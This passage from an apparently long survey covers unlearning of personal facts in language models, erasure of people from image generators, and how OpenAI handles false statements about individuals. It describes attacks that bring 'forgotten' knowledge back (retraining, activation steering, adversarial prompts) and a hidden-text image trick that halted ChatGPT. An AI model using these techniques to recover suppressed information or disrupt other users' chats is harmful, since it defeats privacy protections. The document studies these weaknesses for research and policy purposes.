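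Two of their four topics, Steve Jobs's medical history and Spears's conservatorship, concern selected facts about a person. The results below are for the *Challenger* disaster in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse and adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training.

| Method | Still known, direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Accuracy on facts to keep |
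|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% | 51% |
| GradDiff | 4% | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| NPO | 8% | 12% | 0% | 40% |
| RMU | 8% | 68% | 96% | 50% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

RMU's model would seem to have forgotten nearly everything if it were asked only direct questions. The training data matters as much as the method. When Peleg and colleagues trained with NPO on an earlier dataset, the model still answered correctly for 92% of the facts when the questions were reversed. This fell to zero with their new training questions, which included reversed ones. We would expect this from the reversal curse.

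Unlearning a topic can also make a model fail on unrelated questions that contain a word from that topic. Peleg and colleagues asked models which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". Every model trained on the earlier dataset answered incorrectly or wrote nonsense, except the one trained with JensUn++. Their new retain set includes questions that use words from the topic in unrelated ways. Removing a model's knowledge of Barack Obama would similarly require training questions about Michelle Obama and other people who share his name.

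### Benchmarks with real public figures

RWKU, which Jin and others introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can forget 200 famous people it learned about in ordinary training. The unlearning method trains on text the model itself writes about each person, without access to the original documents. RWKU also tests whether the model can still reason, answer factual questions and write fluently.

*PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to vision-language models. Its benchmark covers 1,080 public figures of 74 nationalities, with 50,649 text questions and 41,303 questions that include a picture. It includes only questions that a large reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered correctly. An unlearning method gets the model, the person's name and one photograph, and can also use text that the model has written about the person.

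To measure side effects, Chen and colleagues find five "neighbors" for each target person, the public figures most similar in occupation, nationality, year of birth, fame and appearance. Because the neighbors are chosen by similarity, the test could easily leave out people connected with the target, such as a spouse or a vice president.

The researchers made Qwen3-VL-8B forget 150 people at once. The scores show how much of the correct answer's wording appeared, in order, in the model's answers to open-ended questions. SGPE is the researchers' own method.

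| Questions | Before | Gradient ascent | SGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, forgotten people | 0.777 | 0.593 | 0.399 |
| Text, neighbors | 0.752 | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Text, unrelated people | 0.763 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| Pictures, forgotten people | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.368 |
| Pictures, neighbors | 0.596 | 0.483 | 0.346 |
| Pictures, unrelated people | 0.629 | 0.499 | 0.352 |

Gradient ascent lowered the text score by 0.184 for the people it was meant to remove and by 0.163 for unrelated people, so most of the apparent forgetting was a general decline. Removal was more selective in tests that targeted one person at a time, where the score fell by 0.254 for the target and 0.100 for unrelated people. Chen and colleagues conclude that scores generally fall more for the target's neighbors than for unrelated people, but in their table the difference is negligible for gradient ascent.

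Much like AlphaEdit, SGPE writes an edit into directions that a set of general prompts doesn't use. It also has a gate that applies the edit only to inputs resembling the target. This worked fairly well for text questions. For pictures, the scores of all three groups fell by about the same amount, so the gate apparently didn't distinguish between the groups' faces.

When the model could choose from a list of answers, its accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people barely fell, from 94.6% to 94.3% with gradient ascent and to 94.5% with SGPE. Either the model still had most of the information, or the wrong options were so easy to rule out that it could guess the answers.

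### Removing an identity or selected facts

Someone who wants a model to stop revealing certain facts about them may not want it to forget everything about them. Guang and colleagues designed PPU-Bench around this distinction. It has 12,167 questions with pictures, each with a text-only version, and covers three kinds of unlearning request. Complete unlearning removes everything about a person, while selective unlearning removes only the facts that the researchers classed as sensitive. In personalized unlearning, three language models consider each profile from the person's point of view and vote on which facts that person would want removed. Guang and colleagues acknowledge that these votes can't replace asking real people.

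The table shows how accurately Qwen3-VL-8B answered classification questions before and after GradDiff. In complete unlearning, the facts to keep are about other people. In the other two cases, they are other facts about the same people.

| Request | To remove, with picture | To remove, text only | To keep, with picture | To keep, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% → 14% | 60% → 62% | 62% → 63% | 62% → 65% |
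| Selective | 65% → 35% | 60% → 31% | 60% → 64% | 62% → 65% |
| Personalized | 62% → 59% | 57% → 53% | 61% → 65% | 63% → 65% |

After complete unlearning, the model could no longer answer questions about a person from a photograph, but it answered as well as before when given the name. It had lost the connection between the face and the identity but kept the facts. New photographs of the same people also brought back more answers than reworded questions did.

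Selective unlearning reduced both scores, probably because the model still had to answer other questions about the same photograph. It couldn't do that if it failed to recognize the face, so it had to treat individual facts differently. But the model's score on the general image test also fell, from 90% to 84%. In Gemma 3 12B, the same method reduced that score from 83% to 62%.

In personalized unlearning, GradDiff barely removed the facts to forget. Guang and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever the loss on a fact to forget was less than 1.5 above the loss on a fact to keep about the same person. Since the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, the typical token probability for a fact to forget should be at most $e^{-1.5} \approx 22\%$ of that for a fact to keep. Accuracy on the facts to forget then fell to 23% with pictures and 32% without, while accuracy on the facts to keep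 stayed within a percentage point of its original level.

Removing selected facts is therefore more realistic than removing everything about a person, provided someone can list the facts and define their boundaries. It is also easier to test, because a model that should still answer that Steve Jobs founded Apple would fail if it refused every question about him. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that removing a short list of facts isn't enough if the aim is for the model to have no information about someone.

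### Has the model lost the information or hidden it?

A model that gives no answer may have lost the information, or it may have learned not to produce it. One way to tell is to train the model a little more and test whether the information returns. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that accuracy on supposedly deleted facts could return to 88% of its level before the deletion. The retraining data did not include those facts or anything from which the model could deduce them, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

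Even harmless training can bring back what a model was made to forget. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors and found that forgotten content returned after models were trained on unrelated text with similar sentence structure. The content returned completely with SCRUB, which had suppressed the answers sooner than gradient ascent or NPO. A company could therefore undo a removal by accident in its next round of training.

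Forgotten information can sometimes be recovered without retraining the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some of the forgotten information about TOFU authors by changing a model's activations. The researchers derived the change from a different group of authors, so it can't have supplied the missing facts. They concluded that unlearning acts more like suppression than removal. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), adversarial prompts recovered forgotten material from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 40%, 80% and 0% of attempts for three concepts after unlearning with DPO. The prompts never worked after gradient ascent, but they would also fail on a model too damaged to write sensibly.

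In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked inside models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Their test used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and did not involve people. Some of the models did little better than guess on these questions. But 凤凰网 reports that when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

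The same report describes two ways that training hid the models' knowledge. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance in the model's processing. Others, including those trained with gradient ascent and NPO, seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. Part of the suppression came from units that respond to all kinds of text, which became 3 to 50 times as active.

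For two other methods, a small change to the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, changing a few dozen of about 460,000 units brought back some answers.

A model might store a broad subject like cybersecurity differently from facts about one person. Still, the results for invented authors and the accuracy on PRMU's multiple-choice questions point to the same conclusion. A trigger that responds to the subject of a text would also explain why RMU's model failed to answer direct questions about the *Challenger* but answered most of the reverse and indirect ones.

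### Methods that aim to remove more

If most methods change only how a model uses its knowledge, it may help to target the weights that hold it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) looks for a concept's features in the model's weights and erases them. It reports more precise and reliable removal than earlier methods. *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) argues that knowledge often comes back because editing methods ignore the embedding layer, which supplies each token's starting vector. Its method edits that layer too. This could cause trouble when people share a name. Changing the starting vector for the token "Obama", for example, would affect both Barack and Michelle Obama.

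*Making LLMs Truly Forget* treats related facts as links in a network. It finds the routes by which a model could infer a forgotten fact and removes the smallest set of links that blocks them all. The paper reports much deeper forgetting while the model stays useful. However, this deeper removal can also take away information about other people. If a model could infer Obama's wife through either of his daughters, for example, blocking both routes would mean removing at least one fact about each daughter's parents.

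Another option is to build a model so that its knowledge is easier to remove. *Co-LMLM* describes language models that keep facts in an external memory. Researchers deleted the entries about a TOFU author, and the model passed the benchmark's test without becoming less useful. When they blocked access to the memory, they found that much of the factual knowledge had moved out of the weights. This approach can't help with a model that has already stored its facts in its weights.

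Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related method that AE Studio, an AI company, developed with Anthropic to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects. During the original training, the method directs knowledge about each subject into a small module that developers can later delete. AE Studio reports that the removal held when its researchers tried to train the knowledge back in, while a model treated with a leading unlearning method returned almost to its original level. This is the strongest evidence here that a network can lose knowledge rather than just suppress it, but the modules cover whole subjects such as virology. To use the method for individual people, a developer would need to create a module for each person before training began and decide where to put facts that involve two people, such as Obama choosing Biden as his running mate.

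## Removing a person from an image generator

An image generator can draw Tom Cruise in scenes that nobody photographed, so it must hold some information about his face. Concept erasure changes the generator to stop it from producing a given person, style or object. The better methods usually stop a generator from drawing a celebrity when the prompt contains the celebrity's name. But they also alter its pictures of other people, and some leave it able to produce the erased face by other means.

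### How a name becomes a face

Most studies use Stable Diffusion, a family of open text-to-image diffusion models. In training, the model receives a compressed picture with random noise added and learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 30 to 50 steps. If the prompt includes "Tom Cruise", every prediction shifts a little, and his face gradually appears.

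The name enters the picture in two stages. A text encoder, which in older versions is CLIP's text network, turns the prompt into one vector $c_j$ for each token. Cross-attention layers in the image network then bring those vectors into the picture. At each position in the picture, such a layer computes

$$\sum_j p_j\, W_v c_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attention that the position gives to token $j$, and the matrix $W_v$ determines what the token contributes. Another matrix, $W_k$, helps determine the attention shares.

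An editor can change the text encoder, the two cross-attention matrices or the whole image network. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi et al., 2026) retrains only the encoder, until a second network can no longer distinguish the encoder's vectors for prompts with the unwanted concept from its vectors for matching prompts without it. This takes seconds, but it leaves the image network unchanged.

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how the size and direction of the cross-attention weights affect an image. Halving the weights had almost no effect on a picture of a cat, but slightly rotating all the weights in a layer together changed what the picture showed. A word's effect on the picture therefore seems to depend much more on the direction of these weights than on their size.

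### Training the model away from a name

Gandikota and others introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and generate a picture of the person up to some intermediate step.
2. Run the frozen copy on this half-finished picture twice, once with the person's name and once with an empty prompt. The difference between its predictions is what the name contributes.
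3. Train the model so that, when it receives the name, it predicts the opposite of that contribution.
4. Repeat with other half-finished pictures.

If $\epsilon(\text{name})$ and $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ are the frozen copy's two predictions, the target in step 3 is

$$\epsilon(\varnothing) - \gamma\,\big[\epsilon(\text{name}) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose one number in the prediction is 3 with the name and 1 without it. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the target is $1 - 1.5 \times 2 = -2$, so the name now pushes the picture away from the person.

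Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEM* that ESD is slow because every training step needs a new half-finished picture. They add that it tends to erase too much. The name contributes features that many faces share as well as features particular to the person, and ESD's training target reverses both.

### Solving for new cross-attention weights

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, requires no training. The editor chooses a replacement for each name, such as "a man" for "Barack Obama", and lists other concepts to keep. If the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ are the text vectors for the names, the replacements and the concepts to keep, UCE looks for the change $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$ that minimizes

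$$\lVert (W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_* \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)C_0 - WC_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the layer treat Obama's name like "a man", and the second keeps its response to everything else on the list. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = W(C_* - C_1)\,C_1^\top\left(C_0C_0^\top + C_1C_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

This has the same form as a MEMIT edit to a language model, with text vectors as the keys. It also has the same weakness, because it can change the output for other people whose text vectors overlap with Obama's.

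### Why erasing one face changes others

Celebrities are a hard case because their faces have so much in common. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time, and used an automated detector to check whether the model could still draw others. The erasure method ESD lowered the success rate for randomly chosen celebrities only slightly, from 78.7% to 78.1%, but lowered it from 82.2% to 68.6% for the five celebrities most similar to the erased person.

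Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to separate a person's identity from the structure that faces share. They build on AdaVD, a method that leaves the weights alone and subtracts the person's direction $t$ from the cross-attention values $W_v c_j$ while the model generates a picture. Their own method, CARE, replaces $t$ with

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

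where the rows of $B$ are the values for $M$ concepts to protect, and $\gamma$ now controls how strongly the method protects them. ROME uses an inverse matrix in much the same way to keep an edit away from other keys.

Suppose the first coordinate of a value represents general facial structure, the second Bruce Lee's identity and the third Tom Cruise's. Lee's value is (1, 1, 0) and Cruise's is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting Lee's direction at full strength reduces Lee's value to (0, 0, 0), but it also removes half of Cruise's facial structure. If the protected concepts use only the first coordinate and $\gamma = 0.2$, CARE's direction is about (0.8, 5, 0). Subtracting this direction removes all of Lee's identity and only 3% of Cruise's facial structure.

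The table compares methods for erasing Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The CLIP score measures how well the pictures match his name, so lower is better. The other columns give the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the pictures of other people changed. MACE and SPM are older methods that require training.

| Method | CLIP score, Lee | FID, Marilyn Monroe | FID, Anne Hathaway | FID, Tom Cruise |
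|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.77 | – | – | – |
| MACE | 25.04 | 74.80 | 75.05 | 71.20 |
| SPM | 27.75 | 26.89 | 9.46 | 28.54 |
| AdaVD | 20.67 | 6.68 | 6.39 | 13.11 |
| CARE | 18.42 | 3.29 | 5.07 | 5.89 |

Upman and colleagues copied the numbers for the other methods from the AdaVD paper, so small differences may come from the setup. But in a smaller test where they ran both methods themselves, CARE changed the Cruise pictures less than AdaVD did (6.53 against 11.72). When they erased Melania Trump, however, the pictures of Anne Hathaway changed slightly more with CARE than with AdaVD.

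Protecting other faces too strongly also protects the person the editor wants to remove. With $\gamma = 0.1$, Lee's CLIP score was 30.01, almost the same as in the unedited model. Erasure also weakened when the protected concepts were closely related to him.

### Erasing ten people at once

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) erased ten celebrities together, including Margot Robbie, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. They used 2,000 prompts to test the erasure and 1,500 prompts for 15 other celebrities, such as Taylor Swift, to test for side effects. A vision-language model compared each picture with a photograph of the celebrity and rated the likeness from 0 to 4, which the researchers converted to a percentage.

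They also tested whether existing methods improve when trained on 20 varied prompts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving", instead of only "a photo of Henry Cavill". They paired each prompt with the same scene without him. AP and ACE in the table are later methods that, like ESD, train the network's predictions.

| Method | Likeness, ten erased people | Likeness, 15 others | Likeness, 15 others, when only Cavill was erased |
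|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8% | 31.7% | 80.0% |
| UCE | 4.5% | 31.4% | 89.0% |
| AP | 13.6% | 15.0% | 84.4% |
| AP, varied prompts | 6.1% | 51.2% | 87.7% |
| ACE | 29.5% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| ACE, varied prompts | 13.5% | 75.1% | 83.9% |

After AP was used to remove ten people, the generator's likenesses of the 15 people it was meant to keep were barely better than its likenesses of the ten. A company that received ten removal requests couldn't assume that the damage would be similar to the damage from one. Varied prompts roughly halved the remaining likeness for AP and ACE, much as varied biographies help a language model tie facts to a name.

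Pictures of two people cause another problem. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts that named one celebrity to erase and one to keep. Most earlier methods either changed the whole picture or failed to remove the erased person. A similar problem occurs in video generators. *EraseSAE* (2026) reports that when one existing method was used to erase Donald Trump, he was recognizable in 3% of cases, but the other four celebrities were recognizable in only 52%.

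### Erasing a name is not erasing a face

ESD and UCE both specify the person to remove by name. If they only break the link between the name and the face, the model may still draw the person when given a paraphrase or a description.

*SHIFT* (2026) suppresses the cartoon character Snoopy by changing a model's activations. Although the researchers derived the change from his name, it also worked for the paraphrase "Charlie Brown's dog". The CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.01 to 14.38 with the name and from 24.55 to 17.01 with the paraphrase.

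Pham and colleagues got a worse result with Mario, the video-game character. After they erased him with AP, his likeness score averaged 12.7% over all their prompts but 38.1% over those that described him without naming him. With varied training prompts, the score on those descriptive prompts was still 33.8%.

Wei and colleagues tried descriptions of real people, but the unedited model drew the right celebrity only 4% of the time from a short description and 7.5% of the time from a long one, so nearly every erasure method looked successful. The unedited model was much better at drawing everyday objects from descriptions. For these objects, MACE kept the object out of 98.6% of pictures when the prompt named it, but only 70.5% when the prompt was a long description.

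The strongest evidence comes from *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which erased Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion v1.4. It tested whether the model could still generate her from ordinary prompts, from six kinds of alternative text input and from no text at all. STEREO, an earlier method, also trains against alternative wordings.

| Test | No erasure | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
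|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her name in an ordinary prompt | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Alternative text input, highest of six rates | 100% | 98% | 0% | 8% |
| No text | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |

STEREO removed her completely according to every test that uses text, but the model still generated her likeness almost every time when tested without text. Similarly, the unlearned language models still contained answers they no longer produced. A test without text has to specify the person some other way, so part of the likeness could come from the test itself. But the same test rarely worked on the VisualErase model, so the result must depend largely on what remains in the network.

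VisualErase trains on pictures instead of names. Xiang and colleagues took 50 pictures of Swift and replaced her face in each with an invented one. They added noise to each original and trained the network to remove the noise so as to produce the edited version, both with the caption and with an empty prompt. In a similar experiment, Van Gogh's style returned in the test without text 66% of the time after training only with captions, and 2% of the time after training only with empty prompts.

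Xiang and colleagues measured side effects on 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, where VisualErase did about as well as the unedited model. That result is only weak evidence that the model can still draw other singers, whom this kind of training seems most likely to affect.

### What the scores miss

CLIP scores measure how well a picture matches a text. CLIP's person units respond to things associated with a person as well as to the person's face, so a stranger in Bruce Lee's yellow tracksuit might score fairly well as "Bruce Lee". The score can also barely change when the pictures change a lot. After MACE erased Lee, the pictures of Anne Hathaway had an FID of 75, but their CLIP score only fell from 31.96 to 31.91.

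FID has the opposite problem, because it registers any visible change. It describes each set of pictures by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of features from an image-recognition network, then computes

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A high value for Tom Cruise could mean that his face changed, or only that his clothes and the background did. CARE's lower score shows that his pictures changed less, but not that they look more like him.

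Automated likeness ratings measure more directly whether a picture looks like the person, and they can contradict the other measures. When Pham and colleagues added varied prompts to UCE, the pictures of the 15 other celebrities became more similar to the original model's, as measured by CLIP, but their likeness rating fell from 31.4% to 24.4%. These ratings have weaknesses too. The instructions also count body shape, hair and clothing, and a rating of zero can mean either a convincing picture of a stranger or a picture with no usable face.

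Celebrity detectors also make mistakes. In three of the tests with text, the detector labeled a total of eight VisualErase pictures as Swift. Xiang and colleagues looked at all eight and found that none looked like her. In Wei and colleagues' results, erasing one celebrity with MACE apparently raised the model's success at drawing other random celebrities from 78.7% to 89.9%. Erasure shouldn't make a model better at drawing people, so gaps of a few points between methods may mean little.

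### Do the results hold for newer generators?

Many of these results come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 erasure methods, only seven of which have a published test or code for Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, two generators from 2024. Both generators use transformers and predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the picture at each step, instead of the noise. Some methods transfer easily, but Grebe and colleagues left UCE out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3 because adapting it was not straightforward.

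GEM erases a person from an image generator by pulling the model's predictions toward those for a harmless prompt and pushing them away from those for the person. EraseFlow trains on the whole sequence of steps that leads to a harmless picture. GEM's developers tested erasure on the image generator FLUX.1, removing Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel separately. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 100 pictures of the erased person and checked whether Hillary Clinton, Nelson Mandela and Barack Obama were still recognizable.

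| Method | Einstein still recognized | Others recognized | Merkel still recognized | Others recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 1% | 55% | 0% | 68% |
| UCE | 0% | 77% | 0% | 73% |
| EraseFlow | 2% | 58% | 0% | 17% |
| GEM | 1% | 83% | 0% | 75% |

The main pattern from the older models holds here too. Every method removed the named person almost completely, but even the best one made the other three people unrecognizable in about a sixth to a quarter of their pictures. Three people are too few to show who is most at risk of this side effect.

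Grebe and colleagues did not test whether deliberate attempts could bring Einstein back. Stable Diffusion v1.4 rarely drew the right celebrity from a description, even before erasure, but newer generators might do so more often. If a newer model can draw Einstein from a description of his life and work, an edit tied to his name would also have to stop such descriptions from producing him.

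## How companies correct or suppress information about people in deployed systems

When people complain about false statements from ChatGPT, OpenAI mostly controls what the chatbot shows users and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It blocks names, has the model search the web for current facts, and filters people's details out of the training data for later models. OpenAI has told Canadian regulators that it may also try to correct a model by fine-tuning it, but the regulators' account of how it handles such requests includes no example of this. There is much less public evidence about other companies.

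### Two complaints about false statements

In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna privacy group, complained to the Austrian data-protection regulator about a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for one person. Its announcement, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), reports that OpenAI admitted it couldn't correct the information. OpenAI also couldn't tell people what ChatGPT stored about them or where the data came from. noyb quotes OpenAI's defense that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

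The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case because OpenAI's main European office is in Ireland. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025. It was still pending 19 months after the group filed it.

The second complaint concerned a much more serious error about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes were invented, but ChatGPT gave the correct hometown and number of sons, and roughly the correct age gap between them. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template answer. In its *Complaint* (2025), noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI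 delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate answers about him.

By then ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the same answer less likely. OpenAI said the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Neither point shows what a newer model would write about Holmen without a web search. The Irish regulator took over this case too, in June 2025 according to noyb, and was still handling it in October 2026.

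It isn't obvious what an edit should change in a case like Holmen's. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is newly generated, not reproduced from incorrect training data. If the model has no stable association between Holmen and murder, an edit that blocks this story might only lead it to generate a different false story. It would be better for the model to answer that it doesn't know who he is, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person.

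### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can ask a company to correct false data about them. They can also ask it to erase their data on certain grounds, for instance if it had no lawful basis for using the data. This right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

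An EU task force on ChatGPT, quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*, said that warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision published in December 2024. Chiara (2025) lists a breach of the accuracy rule among many grounds for the fine, so we can infer little from its size about the penalty for an inaccurate answer.

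The rules apply only to personal data, and lawyers still debate whether an invented statement about a real person qualifies. Jansen argues it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, the answer about Holmen probably qualifies, since it read like a summary of news reports.

A separate question is whether the model itself contains personal data, in which case the law could apply to the weights as well as the answers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to provide information about people. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely for every person in the training data:

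1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to judge each model separately and consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get personal information out of it. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A company therefore couldn't argue that its model holds no data about Obama just because the information is spread over thousands of units.

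The EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, which matters for unlearning because people who have the weights can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten information. The opinion allows for less demanding tests when only a company's employees can use a model. However, it does not settle whether a filter is enough, because none of the Irish regulator's four questions to the board was about how to correct or erase information about one person in a finished model.

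### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that a prompt naming him, or the law professors Jonathan Zittrain or Jonathan Turley, produced an error message and ended the chat. The same thing happened when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the system must have been checking the model's output.

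Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. The names did not cause errors in the API or the Playground, which developers use to access OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had removed these people from the weights, the change would probably have affected the API and the Playground too.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person whose name OpenAI blocked. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. But Ars Technica found no block on Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, so legal action did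 not always lead to a filter. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block. It did not explain why it had blocked the other names.

The filter did not distinguish between people named David Mayer, so it affected all of them. A teacher with a student of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also let strangers interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name in barely visible type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading the site's pages.

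A filter can't damage what the model has stored about other people, as a weight edit can, but it also removes nothing from the model. If someone asked about the mayor in the bribery case without naming Hood, the model could repeat the false claim about him, and a filter that checks only for his name would let it through.

### How OpenAI handles requests

The most detailed account comes from a joint investigation by four Canadian privacy regulators, summarized in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not later models, though they did consider measures OpenAI had introduced since.

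OpenAI first checks that the information belongs to the person making the request, for example through an email address or telephone number. It then tests whether the model produces the disputed statement and decides what to do case by case. It has four kinds of remedy available, and the evidence for their use varies a good deal:

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence that OpenAI uses it |
|---|---|---|
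| Filter | What users can ask and see | OpenAI described it to regulators, and users ran into it in 2024 |
| Web search | What the model reads before answering | OpenAI described it to regulators |
| Retraining | What later models learn | OpenAI promises to leave out verified details |
| Weight edit | What the current model has stored | OpenAI "may attempt" fine-tuning, with no examples or numbers |

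According to the findings of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI uses a filter when it can't correct the model. It adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist and checks both prompts and answers against it. For public figures, it can now block a single detail and let ChatGPT give the rest, which seems well suited to errors such as a wrong date of birth. The regulators welcomed the change but did not report any test of how well it works.

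Web search is the newer way to handle corrections. When a prompt is about someone who has asked for a correction, OpenAI can steer the model to look the person up and use what it finds. In experiments, putting a correction in the prompt often worked better than editing the weights, so this approach makes sense for people with accurate web pages about them. It may do little for someone like Holmen if little about them is online, and it could make matters worse if the false statement has already spread there.

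Leaving someone out of future training is difficult, as a complaint that began in the Netherlands shows. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of people in its training data, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). It searched for the person's verified email address and found nothing, but it had no way to find every passage about them. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. If that filter also relies on identifiers such as an email address, it will miss an article that gives only the person's name. The person was still dissatisfied in October 2024 but did not reply when the commission later asked about the outcome, so the commission treated the complaint as resolved.

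OpenAI has since built a tool that masks names, telephone numbers and other personal details in its training data, though it keeps the unfiltered originals. It also retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and told the regulators that it had not built its current models on either. Retiring a model takes everything it has stored about a person out of use, but the next model may learn the same things from similar data.

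OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that removing someone from an existing model is "not currently feasible". Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, and the company has no record of which data changed which weights, so it can't exactly undo the effect of a document. This is a weaker argument against editing methods such as ROME, which don't need the original documents. A better argument against those methods is that they are unreliable.

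### Who gets a correction

People with common names have the most trouble getting statements about them corrected or blocked. OpenAI does neither if it can't verify that a statement is about the person who complained. This protects other people with the same name from having it blocked, as happened with "David Mayer", but it leaves the person who complained without a remedy. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how often it can verify whom a statement is about.

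OpenAI may also refuse to remove information about public figures, whom it generally identifies by checking for a Wikipedia page. It is especially reluctant when the information is part of the person's public persona, such as a subject they have been outspoken about.

The federal regulator concluded that OpenAI's measures together now give people an adequate way to request correction and deletion, and it considers the complaint conditionally resolved. The regulators in Alberta and British Columbia were less satisfied because OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent provincial law requires for data collected from the web. OpenAI also agreed to test a rule that its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, even when this information is online.

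### Likenesses in images and video

Companies have also let people restrict the use of their faces. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, asked for a person's consent before other users could put them in a video. That October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate. Such rules limit what users may generate, but they are not evidence that a company has erased anyone from the underlying model, something researchers have tried to do with Stable Diffusion.

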